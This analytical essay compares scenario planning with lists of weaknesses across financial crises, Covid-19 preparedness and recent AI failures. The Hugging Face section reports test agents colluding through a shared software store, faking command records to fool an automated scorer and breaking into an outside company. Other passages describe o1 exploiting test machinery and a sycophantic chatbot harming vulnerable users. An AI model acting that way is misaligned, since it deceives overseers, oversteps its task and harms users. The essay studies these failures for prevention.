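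Without such a record, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. Researchers can also easily mistake a useless indicator for a warning sign. Suppose they have three serious AI incidents and three quiet years, and they test 100 useless indicators, each on or off at random. Each indicator has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six cases, so one or two will probably have a perfect record. The Financial Stability Board had reasons for choosing its proposed indicators for AI suppliers, but their users can't yet tell which matter most. Greenwood and colleagues had more than 1,200 country-years to compare, so they could discover that debt and asset prices are far more informative together than apart.

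The incidents would also have to be comparable. Economists disagree about the exact list of banking crises, but they mean roughly the same thing by the term, and debt relative to GDP means much the same in Sweden in 1988 as in Spain in 2006. Suppliers replace AI models too often for incidents to be comparable in this way, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much a society depends on the models.

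AI also has no safeguard as general as a bank's capital. A dollar of shareholders' money absorbs a dollar of loss from a fraud, a recession or a pandemic, so a supervisor who finds a weak bank knows to ask for more capital. The hospitals' manual fallback protects against far fewer kinds of failure.

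## Can a country prepare for a disease nobody has named? Evidence from biosecurity

Public health has no safeguard as general as a bank's capital either. Masks help against a virus that people breathe out but not against one that mosquitoes carry, and an influenza vaccine doesn't protect against a coronavirus. Health officials therefore have to divide their money between preparing for particular diseases and paying for things that would help in most epidemics, such as laboratories, spare hospital beds and a healthy population. Covid-19 tested both kinds of preparation in almost every country at once.

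### From named diseases to families of viruses

Much of biosecurity, the work of protecting people from dangerous organisms, began with lists. Since the 1990s the US government has kept a list of "select agents", such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, and laboratories need its permission to hold them. In 2015, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa when no approved vaccine existed, the World Health Organization (WHO) listed the diseases that most urgently needed research. Each entry on these lists is in effect a short scenario that names the cause of the harm. This gives laboratories a definite target, but the entries come mostly from past outbreaks and old weapons programmes.

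Too many pathogens might cause an epidemic for a country to list them all. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about half of which might be able to infect people and cause epidemics. By 2020, scientists knew of only a little over 200 pathogens that pass from animals to humans.

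The WHO acknowledged the gap in 2018 by adding "Disease X" to its list, as a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. Covid-19 was a Disease X when it appeared. But nobody can test a vaccine against an unidentified pathogen, so laboratories could not tell from the new entry what to work on.

In *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (2018), Amesh Adalja and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed narrowing the search by judging pathogens by their traits. After interviewing more than 120 experts, they concluded that lists of pathogens had made people think too narrowly. The most worrying pathogen would spread easily between people, especially through the air, and would be contagious before symptoms appeared. It would kill a noticeable share of those infected, few people would be immune, and doctors would have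 no good treatment or vaccine. They thought RNA viruses, many of which mutate quickly, were the most likely to combine these traits, and they wanted more work on the whole class of RNA viruses that spread through the air.

The virus that causes Covid-19 belongs to that class and has all of those traits, so this was a good forecast, made about a year and a half early. But it was broad enough to fit influenza too, so a planner could have read the paper and kept preparing for influenza. Relying on traits can also mislead planners, since HIV has killed more than 40 million people without spreading through the air.

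In 2024 the WHO extended its own approach to families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. For many families they chose a "prototype", a well-understood member that researchers can study in the hope that the results will apply to its relatives.

### A vaccine that began with an older virus

The best evidence for this approach is how quickly the Covid-19 vaccines were developed. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the original shape, but the protein tends to change before the immune system can learn to do so. In 2017, researchers working on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, reported that altering two of the protein's amino acids held it in its original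 shape.

When the genome of the new coronavirus became public on 11 January 2020, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna applied the same alteration and settled on a vaccine design within two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

MERS has killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide, so an official who ranked diseases by death toll might well have cut research on it. That research proved useful because a related virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic. It was partly luck that the new virus came from a family that had already alarmed scientists twice in 20 years. Four decades of work on HIV have still not produced a vaccine.

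Moderna's vaccine depended on general technology as well as research on a named disease. It uses messenger RNA, which can carry instructions for making many different proteins, so the company could build its factory without knowing which virus was coming. But a government that had paid only for the general technology would have had to solve the problem of the spike protein's shape during the pandemic.

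### Finding a virus that nobody is testing for

Detection is one area where the vulnerability method has succeeded. An ordinary laboratory test detects the genetic material of one pathogen, so it cannot identify a pathogen nobody has described. On 26 December 2019 a hospital in Wuhan admitted a 41-year-old man with pneumonia, and tests for influenza and other familiar causes came back negative.

Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai used metagenomic sequencing on fluid from the man's lungs. This method reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. A computer sets aside the human fragments, joins overlapping pieces of the rest and compares the result with known organisms. From about 57 million fragments, the team assembled the genome of a new coronavirus whose closest known relatives infected bats. The vaccine designers worked from that sequence.

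Zhang's team did not have to guess the pathogen, but the method still depended on someone choosing the right patient to sample. It also becomes expensive when the pathogen is rare in a sample. If one fragment in 10 million comes from a virus, a laboratory has to read about 30 million fragments for a 95% chance of finding even one from the virus, and a single fragment is seldom enough to identify something new. This is a difficulty with sewage, which some countries now monitor in this way, because it contains a great deal besides viruses. Software can also identify a new coronavirus much more easily than an organism unlike anything in its database, so even a method that does not look for a particular pathogen relies on earlier work on known families.

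A genome does not show how easily a virus spreads. Chinese officials did not confirm that COVID-19 was passing between people until 20 January 2020. Several laboratories in China had also sequenced the virus days before anyone published its genome.

### What Britain had planned for

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's official risk assessments from 2005 until just before Covid-19. For each kind of risk, officials wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be challenging but plausible. In 2019 they had two for infectious disease.

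| | Pandemic influenza | Another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumed response | None included | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Covid-19 had killed about 226,000 people in the UK by June 2023, well within the table's range, so the size of the disaster should not have been a surprise. The problem was in the last row, where officials expected to trace contacts in a small outbreak but expected most of the illness and death in a large one to happen whatever they did. Neither scenario called for testing people and tracing their contacts on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody had planned to do it.

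The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The expert committee behind the scenario had called such an event likely but declined to estimate anything beyond it. The plans omitted that caution. Successive risk assessments also referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

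Hallett rejected the claim, made to the inquiry by several departments, that Covid-19 had been a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Planners had a scenario, but the real event differed from it in the respect that mattered, as also happened with the stress tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed.

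The planners had also neglected weaknesses they could have found without a scenario. Hospitals and care services were running close to capacity. Heart disease, diabetes and obesity were common, improvements in health had slowed, and the gap in health between rich and poor had widened. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, described risk to the inquiry as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the same three factors that disaster researchers use. Yet most emergency plans did not define which groups were vulnerable. Those that did used only medical conditions and left out poverty, although Covid-19 was more likely to kill people in poor areas.

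This is fairly strong evidence for the vulnerability method, because poor health and full hospitals would have made almost any epidemic worse. But Hallett does not estimate how many lives better public health would have saved, and making a population healthier takes decades. Preparations for influenza were also of some use. Lawyers had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the emergency law of 2020, though it lacked some of the powers ministers later needed.

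### More scenarios and less reliance on likelihood

Hallett recommended that governments keep using scenarios but assess a wider range of them, and consider how each emergency might be prevented, how several might combine, and how each would affect vulnerable people. She also wanted planners to work out what equipment and skills each risk requires, and how badly an emergency would hurt the country given the equipment and skills it already has. She wanted likelihood to count for less, because nobody can estimate it well for rare events and some unlikely events would be catastrophic.

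Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a serious objection to adding scenarios if each one needs its own plan, but a weaker one if the purpose is to find missing capabilities. For example, one extra page describing a coronavirus as contagious as influenza might have shown that the country lacked mass contact tracing.

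In its response the following January, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario, but kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general capabilities. It promised to try out a method by 2026 that is based on how prepared the country is instead of how likely an event is. By July the UK Government (2025) had begun designing that trial with the Royal Academy of Engineering and had published an analysis of 26 long-term risks. Markson reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (2025) that ministers had declined to create an independent statutory body for emergencies, which Hallett had called her most important recommendation.

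In March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). The new strategy is organised around five routes by which diseases spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The department is adapting its plan for airborne diseases to the other four routes and drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" with powers that ministers can select to suit the disease.

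Planning by route of transmission is a sensible compromise, since there are only five routes and each calls for different equipment. But the worst case quoted in the strategy is again an airborne pandemic that nobody tries to stop, now with 840,000 deaths. Officials still need to work out how to prevent most of those deaths.

The government has also practised for a pandemic unlike the last one. In autumn 2025 thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, which used an invented enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that the exercise revealed confusion over who makes which decisions, especially in local government. That confusion would matter in any viral epidemic, but it took a specific scenario to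 reveal it.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) still described Britain's resilience plans as largely out of date, because they deal with one emergency at a time. The committee was also shocked by how concentrated the country's antibiotic supply is. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Antibiotics do not cure viral diseases, but many patients with viral pneumonia also need them for bacterial infections.

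### The best-prepared country in the world

The Global Health Security Index was an attempt to score such weaknesses in every country. It appeared in October 2019, two months before the first known cases of Covid-19. Its creators, who included researchers at Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether the country had a national plan for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2.

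More than 1.1 million Americans then died of Covid-19. Across countries, too, the scores seemed almost worthless at first. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared them with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths. A perfect index would have had a strongly negative correlation.

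Reported deaths are a poor way to compare how well countries prepared. Suppose that in a rich country Covid-19 kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. A fifth of the population is over 65, so 2,400 people in every million die, and doctors record them all. A poor country is less prepared, and its people are twice as likely to die at any age. But only 4% of them are over 65, so 1,760 in every million die, and officials record a quarter of the deaths, or 440. The better-prepared country therefore reports more than five times as many deaths per million.

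*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both problems in turn, comparing countries of similar income 300 days after each country's first case. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with a 10-point higher score.

| Deaths counted | Difference in death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
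| Corrected for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

If the last estimate is right, a country with the American score should have had about 37% fewer deaths than an otherwise similar country with the average score. The confidence interval only just reaches zero, but that means there may be no association. The association was stronger after 100 days, at 16% fewer deaths per 10 points, which would make sense if preparation mainly gives a country more time to respond.

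Other researchers also found that the early results were misleading. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, blamed misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in richer countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the UK and major countries of the European Union, 28 at most, whose records and age structures are more alike. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

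It is not settled whether countries with higher scores on the index fared better against COVID-19. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. After allowing for age and unreported deaths, they found no clear link between the index and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. In 2023, a team that included some of the index's developers found that higher scores went with fewer deaths after adjusting for age, but the result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*.

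The index seems to have measured something useful, though much less than its precise scores implied. It recorded whether a country had laboratories and plans, but could not record whether its leaders would use them. A high total can also hide a serious weakness. The United States ranked 175th for access to health care, and people who fear a medical bill may put off seeing a doctor while they are contagious. Adding up points lets excellent laboratories offset this weakness, even though laboratories do not treat patients. Scoring AI developers on their published safety policies would have both problems.

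### When a scenario could help an attacker

The diseases discussed so far were natural or invented for an exercise, and officials can describe such outbreaks in public without much danger. Describing a deliberate attack can be riskier, because a detailed scenario that shows defenders where to put safeguards may also show an attacker what to do next. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm.

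Even a vague warning can draw an attacker's attention to a weapon. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying publicly how easy they were to make. A detailed scenario written by experts might do more harm, because it could save an attacker years of work on methods that fail.

Nobody can withdraw a detailed attack scenario once it is published, and it takes only one person to publish it. Suppose 20 researchers independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to share. The chance that at least one of them shares it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Many biosecurity researchers therefore discuss detailed attacks only with people who can act on them, and publish the recommended safeguard without the scenario behind it. Readers then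 have to take the reasoning on trust, which removes much of the benefit of writing out assumptions.

Lists of weak points can carry the same danger, depending on the weakness. Crowded hospitals and poor public health make every epidemic worse, and an attacker gains little from reading about them. The dependence on Chinese penicillin is more sensitive, but a hostile government could learn of it from trade statistics. Parliament is also unlikely to pay for a new factory if nobody mentions the problem. A list of companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking their customers would be much more dangerous, because an attacker could use it to choose a supplier.

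Software engineers who find a flaw tell the manufacturer first and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, or once there is a repair. The hospitals could do the same. They can announce that they have no manual fallback, but they should delete the night pharmacist's old login before anyone writes about it. In biology a repair may take years, so the flaw would have to stay secret for much longer.

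Keeping a risk assessment secret also excludes people who might notice a mistake. The UK classifies its full risk assessment and publishes a shorter version. The first external review of the full assessment began in January 2021, a year into the pandemic, and the reviewers recommended using a range of scenarios for every risk.

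## Which method would have caught recent AI failures?

Britain's Covid-19 inquiry could compare the country's plans with the pandemic that followed. We can now make a similar comparison for some serious AI failures by checking whether earlier writing described each failure in a scenario or named the weak point in a list of weaknesses.

### Rules for the test

A method gets credit only for work done before the failure. A scenario passes if it described what the AI system would do, to whom and roughly why, even if its dates were wrong. A list of weaknesses passes if it named the weak point precisely enough for an inspector to check it. For example, "all the test agents install software from the same place" is precise enough, but "poor security" is not. Either kind of warning helps only if someone who believed it would have made the right repair.

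Even with these rules, hindsight favours the vulnerability method. After a failure, people can always find some weakness behind it, and somebody has usually complained about that weakness before, whereas the writer of a scenario has to commit to a particular chain of events. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

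One correction is to ask how long the list was. Suppose a review of the hospitals lists 200 weaknesses, the managers can fix only ten, and one of the 200 later causes a disaster. Picking ten at random would have given the managers a 5% chance of fixing that one, so the review deserves much credit only if it ranked that weakness near the top.

People know about these three cases because something went wrong, so no rule for judging them can show how often either method raises a false alarm.

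### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many of their figures are estimates because the transcripts were so long that AI had to do much of the reading.

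The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw couldn't be used to get the flag.

The agents all installed software from one internal store, and some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages by creating folders in the store. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

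Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fake a legitimate attack. Some hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's private data. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents were running their own code on the company's servers, in an intrusion that involved about 700 of them.

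METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and were less focused on stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

Scenario writers had described parts of this. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches the fictional Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In a few rigged demonstrations, it tries to get better ratings by hiding evidence that it failed a task. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes both passages, which the group wrote more than a year before the break-in. Ajeya Cotra's story about Alex also depends on a model that learns to get high ratings by whatever means work.

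Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. None of the best-known scenarios has hundreds of agents meeting by chance and attacking an outside company over a test score. In most stories, AI systems cooperate to gain power or escape. These agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores.

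The usual scenarios might also have led a company to watch for the wrong thing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the record of a command they ran. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were trying to fool the automated scorer. A monitor looking for plots against OpenAI's staff could have missed this, while one looking for cheating would probably have caught it.

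This type of weakness was known long before the scenarios were written. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained that programs meant to be confined can pass information through resources they share. Apollo Research's review of what an AI can reach, described earlier, would also have led an assessor to ask what else the agents could do with the software store. To stop the messages, OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate store, or at least a separate part of one. Cutting the agents' permissions would not have been enough, because they left their messages using only the permission they needed to install software.

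That repair would probably have kept the attack small. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have. But one agent found both the credentials and the first way to make Hugging Face's servers leak data, so an agent working alone might still have made some progress.

Lampson's warning applies to nearly every shared computer, so by itself it would have been one entry on a very long list of weaknesses. A near miss that OpenAI described in September 2024, in its safety report on the model o1, was a much better guide. During a hacking test, a bug kept the target machine from starting. The model found a badly configured control interface on the computer running the test and used it to print the flag, the text it was supposed to get from the target. So 22 months before the break-in, OpenAI had published a case of a model that was given an impossible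 task and used test machinery within its reach to get the answer. Someone who took that case seriously would have put impossible tasks and reachable test machinery at the top of the list.

OpenAI also had later evidence in its own records. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. A later METR review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

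### Cryptography built for a different threat

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms.

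Nobody has said publicly whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He told people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

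RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect a large share of internet traffic. RSA is secure only if nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built such a computer, but Shor's result gave cryptographers a specific scenario to prepare for. NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

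The expected threat in this scenario was quantum computers, but the new weaknesses came from AI. NIST had prepared for quantum computers by replacing the old mathematics, which also protects against anything else that breaks it. Anthropic and OpenAI say the replacement standards are unaffected because they use different mathematics. If governments had instead tried to stop people from building quantum computers, that would not have protected against these findings.

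Luck also played a part. Both main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the same week, Anthropic published separate AI-assisted results that weaken the theory behind them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company says it is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run.

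The lattice attack is not practical because it needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more computation than older attacks, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. The group worries about how the computation needed for an attack grows as designers scale up the standards. Suppose an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of the problem. Doubling n from 100 to 200 raises the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰. If an attack takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)² steps, a simple example of slower growth, the same doubling raises the number only from about 2⁴⁴ to 2⁵⁸. Longer keys therefore add much less security against the second kind of attack.

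If AI had found a practical attack on lattices and none on RSA, the switch from RSA to lattice-based encryption would have replaced a secure system with a broken one. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for NIST's standards designed to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

Several people had warned about depending on a few algorithms, without knowing what would break them. Guidance for internet engineers from 2015 recommended designing systems that can change algorithms, because algorithms weaken as mathematicians find better attacks. In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes that do not use structured lattices. In March 2025 it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC uses different mathematics. These warnings pass the test because they were specific, an engineer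 could check a system against them, and they did not depend on knowing the trigger.

CIRG now recommends standards with more diverse designs, systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly, and hybrids that combine two kinds of mathematics. This advice doesn't count as foresight, because Anthropic had shown its lattice results to several CIRG members two weeks earlier.

A hybrid stays secure as long as either of its parts does. If each part has a 5% chance of being broken within ten years, independently of the other, the chance that both break is 0.25%. If a tenth of the breaks come from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 0.7% under the beta-factor model described earlier. The shared fraction may well be larger now, because an AI model that is good at mathematics in general could attack both parts.

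There was also some warning of the trigger. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms.

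So the quantum scenario led to the replacement, but whether it helps depends on how quickly people can install it. Otto reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. In December the National Security Agency told owners of sensitive systems to list the algorithms they use and find equipment they cannot update. The hospitals would need such an inventory too. Their supplier signs each update to show it is genuine, and a machine that can't accept a new signature scheme would remain open to forged updates for years.

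### Harm to chatbot users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged him instead of steering him towards help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions, and several US states sued in 2026. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

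*AI 2027* barely covers this kind of harm. It predicted that in late 2025, AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. When the AI Futures Project later graded the prediction, it named one possible counterexample, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", and did not mention the lawsuits. The prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, so it is hard to score against a conversation in which a distressed person and a chatbot reinforce each other for months.

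The same passage in *AI 2027* describes Agent-1 as often sycophantic, meaning it tells people what they want to hear. *AI 2027* identified the hazard but described it affecting a different group of people, OpenBrain's researchers.

Paul Christiano's looser story, in which companies pursue whatever they can measure and end up manipulating customers, comes closer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. The company said it had begun using users' thumbs-up ratings as an extra training signal and had no specific test for flattery before release. This is a small version of the mechanism Christiano describes, but he does not single out vulnerable users, and it would have been hard to derive a particular safeguard from his story.

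A company that relied only on catastrophe scenarios would have missed the danger, since the people who wrote them were not trying to predict individual deaths.

Other writers had focused on the users. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed that brief use of such a simple program could cause delusional thinking in ordinary people. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, listed 21 risks from language models, including that people who treat a chatbot as human may come to rely on it in unsafe ways. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. His warning passes the test because he named the exposed group and suggested a mechanism, though it is also in effect a very short scenario.

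A reviewer could even have estimated how many users were at risk. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to a US government survey. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. If those users resembled American adults, about 5 million of them had such thoughts each year.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT's safeguards failed for one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people every week.

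These warnings would have given OpenAI good reason to involve psychiatrists early and to test how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But the earlier reviews did not identify the safeguard that failed, which was supposed to make ChatGPT refer people in crisis to a helpline. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that such safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so an inspector who tested only short ones might have found nothing wrong.

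As with Hugging Face, an earlier incident was a more specific guide. In October 2024 a mother in Florida had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its characters for months. Anyone who asked whether the same thing could happen with ChatGPT would have had to consider long conversations and teenage users.

### Forecasts of speed

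Detailed scenarios have done much better at predicting how fast AI would improve. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what happened. On the measures it could quantify, AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that took 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 in reality. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

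The details were more mixed. In the scenario, models scored 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

The 65% figure also depends on how the graders average the results. The simple average of the individual predictions was 75%, but seven of those 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category. They were also grading their own predictions, although they published their calculations.

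The writers' separate forecasts moved later as 2025 went on, then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

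*AI 2027* can be behind schedule on one grading and ahead on the other because they measure different things. The first covers test scores, money and computing power in 2025. The second covers how much AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026, and it relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of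 its pace. That range is not independent evidence, because he takes it from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and Kokotajlo and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given that only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. People who thought such mathematics was decades away had little reason to write a scenario in which AI undermined cryptography in 2026.

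These gradings are almost entirely about speed, money or ability, and a writer can be right about all three but wrong about how AI will do harm. The clearest prediction about failures that the AI Futures Project graded was that extreme incidents in public use would stop, and the group was unsure whether that had held up. *AI 2027* was more accurate about the motive for cheating, but it predicted serious lying only in rigged demonstrations. Its most important claims about failure concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can score them.

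A good forecast of how fast AI will advance still helps someone with a list of weaknesses decide what to inspect first. A company that believed *AI 2027* in April 2025 had reason to expect its own models to become skilled at hacking within a year or so. It could have put isolating its test agents at the top of its list well before July 2026.

| Case | What earlier scenarios had said | What earlier lists of weaknesses had said |
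|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | AI would hack well and cheat for better ratings, but not in large groups or against an outside company | Confined programs can communicate through shared resources, one of very many known weaknesses |
| Weak cryptography | Quantum computers would break the old algorithms, which was the wrong trigger but led to a useful replacement | Too many systems depend on a few algorithms and cannot easily change them |
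| Harm to chatbot users | AI would flatter researchers, and companies would use it to manipulate customers | Some users are prone to delusions or trust chatbots too much, but nothing about safeguards that weaken in long conversations |

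## Which method persuades decision-makers?

OpenAI published a small version of the Hugging Face problem well before the break-in, but nobody fixed it. A warning helps only if somebody notices it, believes it and acts on it, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Researchers have studied each effect, but mostly by comparing a story about one person with statistics or a plain argument. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a catastrophe scenario is more persuasive than a list of weaknesses.

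### Getting noticed

Stories come to mind more easily than statistics, according to a column from RIETI, a Japanese economics institute. In an online experiment, Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people either a statistic about a product's reviews or one reviewer's story. A day later, the statistics had lost 73% of their effect on people's beliefs, and the stories only 32%. An official who votes days after reading a report may remember a story from it better than the statistics.

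Yet talk of human extinction does not always get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

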